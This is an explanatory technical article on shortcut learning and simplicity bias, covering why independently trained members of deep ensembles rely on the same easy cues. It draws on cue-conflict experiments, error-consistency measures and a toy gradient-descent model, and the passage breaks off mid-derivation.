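# Why independently trained neural ensembles converge on the same shortcut features

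## Ensembles, shortcuts and what the training data leave open

A deep ensemble is a small group of neural networks with the same design and training set but different random starting weights. Practitioners average the networks' predictions to improve accuracy. They also treat wide disagreement on an input as a warning that the training data did not determine the answer, and close agreement as a reason to trust the prediction. This only works if the networks disagree wherever the data allow more than one answer, and often they don't. When two properties of the input predict the label equally well in training, separately trained networks tend to rely on the same one, usually the one that is easier to learn. They then agree on inputs where another network that fits the training data equally well would give a different answer.

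### The deep-ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the method in what is now its standard form. Each network outputs a probability for every possible label. It trains on a proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that no forecast can improve on by departing from the true probabilities (ordinary cross-entropy is one). The recipe starts M networks from independent random weights, with M = 5 as the recommended default, and trains each on the whole training set in its own random order. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average

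$$p_E(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of the m-th network. An optional extra, adversarial training, adds slightly perturbed copies of the inputs to smooth the predictions.

Older ensemble methods often gave each member different data. In bagging, each member trains on a random resample of the training set, which on average contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling gave enough variety for good performance. Members trained this way differ only because they start from different weights and see the examples in a different order, since nothing else in the method encourages them to differ.

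The usual account separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data could in principle reduce. A single network's probabilities can express aleatoric uncertainty, and an ensemble is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty as well by averaging over what Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call "multiple models consistent with the training data". The loss pushes every member towards the same answers near the training examples, but training doesn't fix their outputs far from those examples. Networks with different training histories should therefore extrapolate differently, and their disagreement should indicate epistemic uncertainty. The idea has held up well enough that the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still ranks deep ensembles as the gold standard.

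The original experiments supported it too. The team trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed them letters of the alphabet. The entropy of the averaged prediction (how evenly it spreads over the labels) rose on the letters as the team added members, and it rose much faster than under Monte Carlo dropout, a rival method that gets its variety by randomly switching off units in one network. Networks trained on photographed house numbers and shown everyday objects also became less certain, as did networks trained on dogs and shown other ImageNet categories. To find the inputs that divided the members most, the team defined disagreement as

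$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_E(y \mid x)\big),$$

the summed divergence of each member from the average. Divided by M, this is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, a quantity that much of the later literature uses.

In the letter experiment, the ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. The letter belonged to none of the training classes, but it contained a cue that all the members had learned to use in the same way. Most of the other test inputs were entirely unlike the training data. None of these experiments used inputs that combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, which are the inputs on which shortcuts cause errors.

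### What a seed changes and what it leaves alone

A seed is the number from which a training program generates its random choices. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the main ones: the initial weights, the order of the data, augmentation (random changes to training examples, such as crops and flips), and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Some hardware also adds tiny variations that no seed controls and that an engineer can only turn on or off.

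Varying one source of randomness in training can make test accuracy vary almost as much as varying all three. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. With all three fixed, training produced the same network every time. When only the initial weights varied, the standard deviation in test accuracy across 4,000 runs was 0.158%, compared with 0.160% when all three varied. Similarly, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that varying either the initial weights or the data order alone gave language models most of the benefit of ensembling, with data order helping somewhat more.

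A spread of 0.16% is more or less negligible on data like the training data, but models that close can still differ widely on other data. In the models of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the initial weights or the data order left accuracy on familiar data unchanged, yet either change often moved accuracy on unfamiliar data by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%. Because seeds can have such large effects, it is interesting that they often have little.

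*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. The pipeline includes everything that stays the same from seed to seed, such as the training data, the architecture, any pretrained weights, the loss, the optimizer and the augmentation rules. If those rules call for cropping images, the seed determines which crop the network sees at a given step. The members of a deep ensemble share one pipeline and differ only in their seeds. If the pipeline favours a cue, every member inherits that bias, and averaging over more members won't remove it.

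### Colour and shape

The simplest case has two cues that each predict the label. Suppose a training set contains only red circles, green squares and blue triangles, labelled 1, 2 and 3. A network can reach perfect accuracy using colour alone or shape alone.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) formalise this setup in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. An image $X_{ij}$ has colour $i$ and shape $j$, each running from 1 to $L$. The "diagonal" training set contains only images with $i = j$, so both cues always point to the same label. The test set contains the other combinations. If red is colour 1 and square is shape 2, a red square has label 1 by colour and label 2 by shape, and the network's prediction shows which cue it learned. Each network gets two scores, its accuracy on the full grid labelled by colour and its accuracy on the same grid labelled by shape. A network that always follows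 colour scores 100% on the colour labelling and $1/L$ on the shape labelling (33% with three colours and three shapes), because the two labels agree in only $L$ of the $L^2$ cells.

It follows that no network can be perfect on both labellings. In terms of weights, let $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ be all the settings that fit the training set. The settings that implement the colour rule and the settings that implement the shape rule both lie inside it, and they don't overlap:

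$$\Theta_{\text{colour}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}} \cap \Theta_{\text{shape}} = \emptyset.$$

The training loss is zero throughout both regions, so it gives no reason to end up in one and not the other.

A cue can also be missing at test time. If the members of an ensemble learned to classify by colour, their outputs on a grey square depend on incidental effects of training that may well vary with the seed, so they might disagree. A red square has a familiar colour, and the same members can be unanimous and confident about it. Testing on only one of these squares would give a misleading picture of the ensemble.

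The same setup occurs in reinforcement learning as well as image labelling. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then placed them in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. Whether going to the gem is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about lines or yellow things, and nothing in training distinguishes the two goals.

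### Shortcuts and the near-optimal set

The "right" cue depends on what people want from the system. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) bases its definitions on this idea. A shortcut feature helps a model on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on systematically different data. An intended feature, the one the designers had in mind, works on both. The change from one kind of data to the other is called a distribution shift. For example, a network that learned to recognize cows by the grass around them does well on cows in pastures but fails on a cow on a beach.

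In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, the training images always show stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The two can be told apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. A fully connected network learned location, and it fell to random guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere. People would normally go by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that no network could infer that preference from the training data. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have used location at all. It would have learned a different rule from the same images, so the rule learned depended on the architecture as well as the data.

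The standard way to write down what the data leave open is the near-optimal set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the predictors that a pipeline could in principle produce, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of predictor $f$ on data like the training data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

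for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. This is essentially the set that D'Amour and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors from this set, all with equally strong held-out scores, and such predictors may behave very differently in deployment. More validation data of the same kind can't separate them, since for small $\varepsilon$ they give nearly identical answers on such data. Separating them takes a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to expose which features a model relies on, like the red square.

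Lee and colleagues conclude that someone who has only the training data should spread belief as widely as possible over the near-optimal set. An ensemble that did this would include networks that classify by colour and networks that classify by shape. They would disagree about the red square, correctly reflecting that the training data don't determine its label.

### Two reasons why every member may use the shortcut

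All five members of an ensemble could fail on the red square in the same way for two different reasons, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguished in their 2020 preprint.

In a structural failure, the shortcut makes the model more accurate on data like the training data. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that relies on surgical ink markings. Doctors draw the ink around lesions they already suspect are malignant, so it carries information that a blurry photograph of the skin may lack. The most accurate predictor for that dataset has to use the ink, so the failure comes from a dataset unsuited to the purpose rather than from a fault in training.

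In an underspecified failure the shortcut buys no accuracy. Several cues fit equally well, and something other than the data picks among them.

Let $Y$ be the label, $C$ the intended feature and $S$ the shortcut. Under log loss, the best predictor given only $C$ has expected loss $H(Y \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once $C$ is known. The best predictor given both features has expected loss $H(Y \mid C, S)$, and the gap between the two losses is the conditional mutual information $I(Y; S \mid C)$. If the gap is positive, the optimal predictor must use the shortcut and the failure is structural. In the colour-and-shape training set, each cue fixes the label completely, so the gap is zero whichever cue is the intended feature.

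Real datasets are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues cite chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain inserted to treat it. If the collapse is always visible on the scan, the drain adds no predictive information and the case is underspecified. The case is at least partly structural if some collapses are hard to see, because the drain then improves prediction. The classification also depends on how small a difference in accuracy counts. A shortcut that adds a tenth of a percentage point is strictly part of the optimum, but few engineers would notice if a model didn't use it.

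Retraining from new seeds can help distinguish structural failure from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a failure is structural, identically trained predictors should all share the same defects, so differences between seeds under a stress test are evidence of underspecification. Uniform behaviour across seeds is consistent with a structural failure, but it would also occur if the pipeline led every run to the same small part of a large set of near-optimal predictors. Because reseeding does not search that set exhaustively, D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between seeds as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

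The colour-and-shape training set is designed so that either cue alone predicts the labels, so the structural explanation does not apply. If a fair coin toss determined each run's cue, all five members of an ensemble would learn the same one only one time in sixteen. Yet Scimeca and colleagues found that networks of three different architectures relied on colour much more than shape, with little variation across ten random initialisations. Most of the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained also went for the yellow gem, though several showed no preference. The training data therefore leave open why independent runs so often learn the same cue, and what anyone relying on their agreement can infer from it.

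## Experiments that test which cue each seed learns

Researchers usually find out which cue a network learned by training it on data where two cues each predict the label, then swapping or scrambling one of them at test time. If the predictions change with that cue, the network was using it. Running the test on networks from several seeds shows whether they all learned the same cue.

### The swap test

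The red square from the colour-and-shape example is one form of the test, in which two cues contradict each other on purpose. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used a random version that also works with dozens of cues. Call the cue under test $S$ and the rest of the input $S^c$. For each test example, they replaced the $S$ part with the $S$ part of another example drawn at random, and kept the original label:

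$$\big((x^{S}, x^{S^c}),\, y\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \big((\bar{x}^{S}, x^{S^c}),\, y\big), \qquad \bar{x}^{S} \sim \mathcal{D}^{S},$$

where $\mathcal{D}^{S}$ is the distribution of $S$ in the data as a whole. The replacement looks like any other value of the cue, but it no longer carries information about the label. Blanking the cue out would instead leave the network with a missing cue, as with the grey square.

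With two equally common labels, the replacement matches the label half the time by chance. Scrambling $S$ therefore reduces the accuracy of a network that uses only $S$ to 50%, while scrambling $S^c$ does not affect it. A network that followed each cue equally often when they conflicted would score 75% under either scramble.

Accuracy can miss a cue that has only a slight influence. For example, a network might always follow $S$ when the cues conflict but be less confident than when they agree. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. If scrambling a cue leaves the distribution of logits unchanged, the network ignores that cue. The researchers summarised the results with AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the two classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect).

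The test also needs a control, since a network may fail to use a cue because it can't learn it. The experimenters have to train the same network with the favoured cue removed and check that it learns the other one.

### Slabs, digits and trucks

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they could measure how simple each cue is. Each input is a list of numbers, or coordinates, and each coordinate predicts the label by itself. In a "linear" coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a "slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate in bands, so five bands require four thresholds. One cue is simpler than another if it needs fewer linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as the cue allows.

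Their main synthetic dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-band coordinates, each perfectly predictive. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while scrambling all 49 others at once left it at 1.00 and barely changed the logits. In a control without the linear coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the five-band ones, so they were able to learn them. A second dataset, with one five-band coordinate among many seven-band ones, gave the same result, so the effect doesn't require a linear cue.

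The team also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The data in the proof have one linear cue, one three-band cue and $d-2$ coordinates of noise. After a fixed number of gradient steps from small random weights, the network's weights on the linear cue exceed those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ or more, with a probability that approaches one as $d$ grows. The probability is over the random starting weights, so in this setting almost every seed puts more weight on the linear cue when $d$ is large.

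Shah and colleagues also tested a simple cue that was less predictive than the alternatives. A classifier could reach only 95% accuracy using the linear coordinate, but 100% using any one of the seven-band coordinates. For each of six fully connected networks, they searched 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. All six networks still used only the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. They learned the shortcut even though the alternatives allowed accuracy five percentage points higher, so this is neither a structural nor an underspecified failure.

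For images, the team combined two standard datasets, placing a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half of each picture and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. In the main version, one class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks trained on 50,000 such pictures. The table gives their AUC after the digit half was scrambled, for the main version and two others with different digits or photographs.

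| Network | 0 with car, 1 with truck | 1 with car, 4 with truck | 0 with aeroplane, 1 with ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Scrambling the photographs left AUC at 1.00 in every case, so the networks had learned to read the digit and ignore the vehicle beneath it. The photographs were also predictive, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the cars and trucks alone. But the two cues are not equally predictive, because a network that used only the photograph would make more mistakes than one that used only the digit. The slab data are a cleaner demonstration in this respect, while the joined pictures show that the effect carries over to standard image networks.

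Shah and colleagues report averages with a ± spread, but not the number of runs or the result of each. This matters less for the joined pictures, because a run that had learned the photograph would have scored close to 1 after the digits were scrambled. The spreads for these tests are at most 0.03. If they are standard deviations, even one such run would have made the spread larger than that, unless the team trained well over a hundred copies of each network.

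### Larger networks, adversarial training and ensembles

Small network size and unusual training settings don't seem to explain the result. Shah and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, and it used only the simple cue. On the slab data, changing the optimizer, activation function, dropout rate or weight penalty made no difference, and neither did multiplying the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. The largest networks in the study were standard in 2020 but are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show what scale alone would do.

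Adversarial training, the optional extra in the deep-ensemble recipe, helped with a different problem. In the form tested here, it trains the network on small perturbations chosen to cause as many errors as possible. On the joined pictures it raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still ignored the photographs. (One table lists accuracies near 50% under the heading for scrambled photographs, which would mean the opposite. The text and the other results all point to the digits, so the heading is probably a slip.)

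The slab data show why adversarial training did not solve the problem. Shah and colleagues built a version with ten five-band coordinates, which small perturbations could easily push across a boundary, and ten seven-band coordinates, which were more robust. Adversarially trained networks combined several of the five-band coordinates and ignored the seven-band ones. When the perturbations were too strong for the five-band coordinates to remain reliable, the networks still did not learn the harder seven-band ones. Training failed, and accuracy dropped to 50%.

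The ensemble experiments bear most directly on agreement between seeds. Shah and colleagues ran them only on synthetic data, with training sets small enough for each network to overfit, so that averaging could improve accuracy. In one dataset, noise in the linear coordinate limited its accuracy to about 75%, while the seven-band coordinates predicted the label perfectly. Every network used the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks also scored 75%.

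The other dataset contained only five-band coordinates, all equally simple. Here the seeds did learn different cues. Each network alone scored about 75%, and ensembles of five and ten improved on that by roughly 15% and 20%. With the same kind of network and the same training on both datasets, ensembling helped only when no cue was simpler than the rest.

If accuracy rises with ensemble size, that may not mean the members have learned a good range of cues. Shah and colleagues conjecture that gains in practice come from combining several simple, noisy cues, such as colour and texture, while all the members neglect harder ones such as shape. However, ensembling has helped in some experiments with background shortcuts.

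### An order of preference among cues

In the slab data, the experimenters decided in advance which cue was simplest. Scimeca and colleagues tested which cue networks learn when the cues are visual and have no built-in ranking. Their first dataset shows plain geometric shapes on a black background, and in the training images colour, shape, scale and orientation all match the label. The preference for colour reported earlier was nearly total in two of their three architectures, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, which scored almost 100% when images were labelled by colour and 33% when they were labelled by any other cue. The third, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet-20), also strongly preferred colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

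When the team left colour out of the matching cues, the networks relied on scale instead. This suggests that networks rank cues and move to the next when the preferred one is missing, rather than favouring only colour. To see whether the ranking followed complexity, the team looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for each cue with under 1% error. The size needed rose in the order of preference, from about 1,200 weights for colour to 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. Orientation came last and needed more than 273,000, the most they tried.

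Photographs of faces gave a weaker version of the same pattern. The matching cues were ethnicity, gender and age, and all three architectures preferred them in that order. But none of these cues fully explained how the networks got every matched image right, and Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks were also using a cue nobody had labelled. The swap test can only rank cues that someone has thought of and can change independently.

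The results are reported only as averages and standard deviations over the ten initialisations. For colour, the average is near 100%, which rules out a run that learned shape. The face results are harder to interpret because a middling average could come from ten networks that all mix the cues in the same way, or from a few that rely on ethnicity and a few that rely on age. The standard deviations were mostly small, which favours the first explanation, though the fully connected networks varied somewhat more.

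### How much of weight space each cue occupies

Scimeca and colleagues then asked whether networks prefer colour because far more settings of the weights implement a colour rule. Ordinary training almost never produces an orientation rule, for example, so they trained ResNet-20 on every combination of cue values with orientation as the label. Only an orientation rule fits that data. They did the same for each of the other cues, then measured the region of weight space around each solution in two ways.

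The first test pushed a network's weights away from a solution in a random direction, retrained it for 50 epochs on the images where all cues match, and checked which cue it ended up using. If a network returns to its original cue even after a longer push, that implies the cue has a wider basin of attraction, the region from which training arrives at that cue. Networks pushed far from a colour solution returned to colour. Networks pushed away from the other solutions also drifted towards colour, and those that started at orientation needed the smallest push. From widest to narrowest, the basins were colour, shape, scale and orientation, the same as the order of preference except that shape and scale were swapped. In the face data, the basin order matched the order of preference, but the retrained networks didn't settle on any clear cue.

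For the second measurement, the team connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a curved path through weight space along which the training loss stays at practically zero. The change from one rule to the other was usually abrupt and happened only once. On this path it happened close to the orientation end, so the network used colour rules along most of the path.

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that colour solutions are far more abundant. They may well be right, but neither measurement is of volume, and distances are a poor guide to volume in so many dimensions. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and in that many dimensions, making a ball 1% wider multiplies its volume by a number with more than a thousand digits. Real basins also aren't balls, which makes distance even less reliable as a guide to their volume. The experiments are better evidence of where training goes from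 a given starting point than of what share of all solutions rely on each cue.

Shah and colleagues ran a similar test on the slab data, with the same result. They took a network that already classified perfectly using seven-band cues, blended its weights with random ones, and trained the blend on data that also contained a linear cue. When at least half of the blend was random, the trained network used only the linear cue. With less randomness, it still used the seven-band cues but relied on them much less. Even with no random weights mixed in, the network began to use the linear cue as well. A seed provides only random weights, so a network initialized from one starts training much further from a seven-band solution than any of these blends.

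### Evidence from natural images

All of these results come from data built for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, so they turned to semi-synthetic images, where features are easier to define. An ordinary photograph has no separate digit half to scramble, but researchers can still check whether networks fail on the same photographs.

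Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this called error consistency. Two networks with high accuracy will often be right together by chance, so the measure subtracts the overlap that chance would produce. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, independent networks would both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

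of the images. With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A $\kappa$ of zero means that the networks' successes and failures overlap no more than chance, and a $\kappa$ of one means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same images. Two networks that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance, so an observed overlap of 95% gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.72.

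Their most relevant test set contains cue-conflict images, made from photographs, in which one object's outline carries another's surface texture. Shape and texture normally go together, so a network trained on ordinary photographs could have learned either. Ten people chose the shape's category on 62% to 86% of these images, while sixteen convolutional networks did so on only 12% to 27%. The networks also tended to give the shape answer on the same images as one another. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, quote average consistencies between networks of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67, depending on the kind of altered image. People reached 0.33 with each other on the cue-conflict images, and a standard ResNet-50 reached 0.07 with people.

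The highest value for any pair, 0.79, was for two networks of very different depth and design tested on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues noted that ensembles of such networks may be less effective than hoped. However, they used one downloaded copy of each of the sixteen networks, so they compared designs rather than seeds. Similar errors are also necessary but not sufficient for two networks to share a strategy, since different strategies can fail on the same images.

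Direct evidence on seeds comes from Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, who trained many copies of the same network and tracked each image throughout training. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they computed the share of $N$ networks that classified it correctly after $e$ passes through the data:

$$\mathrm{TPa}^{e}(x, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i^{e}(x) = y\big].$$

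If the seeds learned independently, the share of them that classified each image correctly would cluster around their average accuracy. But when 27 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, within a few passes through the data almost all the copies got nearly every image right or almost all got it wrong. As training continued, the copies learned to classify more images correctly, in much the same order.

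Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so images learned early scored high. They split 26 of the copies into two groups of 13, and the two groups' scores correlated at 0.99. Between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, the correlation was 0.87. The study pools the networks image by image and doesn't follow each seed, but it used collections of 20 to 100 copies on other datasets, where a sizeable group that learned the images in a different order would show up in the distributions. The order also held when different groups of networks trained on different parts of the data, so giving each ensemble member its own sample, as older methods did, would probably not change it much.

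The shared order largely disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on artificial striped patterns, on points from two overlapping clouds, or on photographs with random labels. The team could not find a real dataset on which networks learned in different orders. The order also depends on the kind of learner. One that combines many linear classifiers learned CIFAR-10 photographs in an order that correlated with the networks' order at only 0.35.

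Meding and colleagues objected that such agreement may reflect the test images more than the networks. They trained versions of an 18-layer network, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the initial weights, data order, optimizer or architecture. Error consistency with the original network stayed near 0.7 whatever they changed, and a new architecture lowered it no more than tiny hardware variations did. They trained 30 networks on each of three datasets, and the single runs they plotted beside the averages showed very little spread. Thirteen of the networks all got the same 48.2% of ImageNet's test images right and the same 14.3% wrong, so only the remaining 37.5% could distinguish one network from another.

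When Meding and colleagues removed the images that were trivial or impossible for all the networks, consistency fell sharply, in many cases to near zero. Part of this fall follows from the selection. With only two networks, removing every image on which both succeed or both fail would leave only images on which they disagree, and with 13 the effect is weaker but still present. Meding and colleagues reply that any given pair could still have agreed on the remaining images. Either way, there is reason to set the trivial and impossible images aside, because an image on which every cue gives the same answer can't show which cue a network uses.

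Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the networks make the same errors. Error consistency records only whether an answer was right or wrong, but Hacohen and colleagues also checked which wrong answers the networks gave. If an image were merely hard, the errors should scatter across ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but the 27 copies of ResNet-50 mostly chose the same wrong category. Some of this agreement must come from photographs with a second object or a wrong label. Wrong labels affect around 6% of the test set, according to an estimate that Meding and colleagues cite. The remaining agreement would be expected if the copies had learned the same misleading cue.

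## Why training favours the easier cue from almost any starting point

A seed determines where training starts, so networks trained from different seeds will rely on the same cue if training leads to it from most starting points. Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss. If a cue reduces the loss quickly, the network gives it large weights early in training. Once the network predicts the training labels confidently from that cue, hardly any loss remains for a second cue to reduce.

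### What makes a cue simple

Researchers call the easier cue "simpler", but they measure simplicity in several ways. Shah and colleagues counted the linear pieces in the best decision boundary that a cue allows. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extends the count to whole models, assuming that a network relying on a cue learns the simplest boundary for it. The count works well for the slab data, where the number of bands determines it, but it is much less useful for photographs, since nobody knows how many pieces a boundary between cars and trucks needs.

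Another measure of how easy a cue is to learn is the frequency of the rule that maps it to the label. Almost any function can be written as a sum of waves, and a low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes. The label changes less often along a linear coordinate than along a five-band one, so the linear rule has the lower frequency. Even a fine-grained texture can support a very smooth rule, because this is the frequency of the rule, not of the image. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) cites several studies in which networks learned low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones.

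The rank of a network's weights or internal signals is the number of independent directions along which they vary. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) cites work by Huh and colleagues on a "low-rank simplicity bias" in deep networks. Such a bias could explain why a network neglects a second cue. It doesn't obviously explain why a network favours colour over shape, because a rule that uses only colour could have the same rank as one that uses only shape.

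Researchers can also define a simple cue as one that networks learn early, much as Hacohen and colleagues scored photographs by how soon the copies classified them correctly. This works for any data, but it makes "networks learn simple cues first" true by definition. An explanation needs a property of the cue that researchers can measure without watching the network learn it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proposes explained variance, a measure of how much of the variation a feature accounts for, and proves that, in its model, training picks up features with higher explained variance first.

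*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines a cue's strength with its reliability. Suppose the shortcut has strength $\beta^s$ and matches the label in a share $\alpha$ of the training examples, and the intended feature has strength $\beta^c$. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut faster if

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}.$$

A shortcut that matches the label 95% of the time has to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature for training to favour it. One that matches 75% of the time has to be twice as strong.

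These measures often give the same ranking, but not always. Two coordinates can require the same number of linear pieces, because each needs only one threshold, while one varies over twice the range of the other. That difference in strength alone can be enough for a network to neglect the weaker coordinate.

### Two weights in a race

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let every input be $x = y(a, b)$, so that either coordinate gives away the label. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two cues. The model is

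$$f(x) = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2.$$

Squaring the weights imitates a two-layer network, which multiplies a signal by one weight and then another. The margin, $m = y f(x) = a u_1^2 + b u_2^2$, measures how confidently the model gives the correct answer, and each term is one cue's contribution.

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for an example with margin $m$. Its slope with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Each example's contribution to the weight update is therefore proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.5 at margin 0, about 0.047 at margin 3 and about 0.0025 at margin 6, so an example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence has almost no influence on further training.

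With very small steps, gradient descent follows the equations

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 2a\,\sigma(-m)\,u_1, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = 2b\,\sigma(-m)\,u_2.$$

Write $G$ for the total of $\sigma(-m)$ accumulated over training so far. Then

$$u_1 = u_1(0)\,e^{2aG}, \qquad u_2 = u_2(0)\,e^{2bG}.$$

Both weights grow exponentially in the same quantity $G$, but at different rates.

If $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and both weights start at 0.01, the margin reaches 3 when $G$ is about 1.20. By then $u_1$ has grown to 1.22 and $u_2$ to 0.11. The first cue is only twice as strong as the second, but it contributes about 2.99 to the margin, almost 250 times the second cue's 0.012.

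Training for longer hardly increases the second cue's contribution. At margin 6 it contributes about 0.017. By the time it contributed 1, the first cue would contribute 20,000, and the training time needed to reach a given margin grows roughly exponentially with that margin. But the model can learn the second cue if the first is missing. The second weight then keeps growing, and it alone brings the margin to 3 once $G$ is about 2.58.

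This happens because the first cue's lead compounds and the loss stops supplying gradient before the second cue can catch up. In a plain linear model, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with both weights starting at zero, growth does not compound. The cues would then contribute 2.4 and 0.6 at margin 3, so the second would still have some influence.

The starting weights are the only thing in this model that a seed can change. For the two cues to contribute equally at margin 3, the second weight must start at about 0.13, some 13 times larger than the first. More generally, with these strengths the required ratio is

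$$\frac{u_2(0)}{u_1(0)} = \frac{m^{1/4}}{\sqrt{u_1(0)}},$$

so smaller starting weights make the seed matter less. If the first weight starts at 0.0001, the second has to start about 130 times larger.

Suppose each run draws both starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The harder cue then contributes more than the easier one at margin 3 in only about one run in 200, so all five members of an ensemble would almost always favour the easier cue. If instead $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, the harder cue contributes more when the second weight starts at least 1.6 times as large as the first, which happens in about a third of runs. When $a$ equals $b$, the ratio between the weights never changes, so the seed alone determines which cue contributes more.

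### Gradient starvation

Once the network can use the easier cue to classify the examples that contain both, those examples provide little training signal for the harder one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this in which a feature found in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature found in only some of them.

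Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The team then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them with a narrow gap, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer, a different architecture and several standard regularizers all failed to restore the curved boundary. Because the gap is narrow, the straight boundary passes close to the data, and a small disturbance can push a point across it even though the network is confident about nearly every training example.

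To define starvation for more general data, they replace the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights. The approximation is good for extremely wide networks. It makes the vector of outputs on the training examples $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \Phi_0\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the weights and $\Phi_0$ records how much each output changes with each weight. With $Y$ as the diagonal matrix of labels, the singular value decomposition

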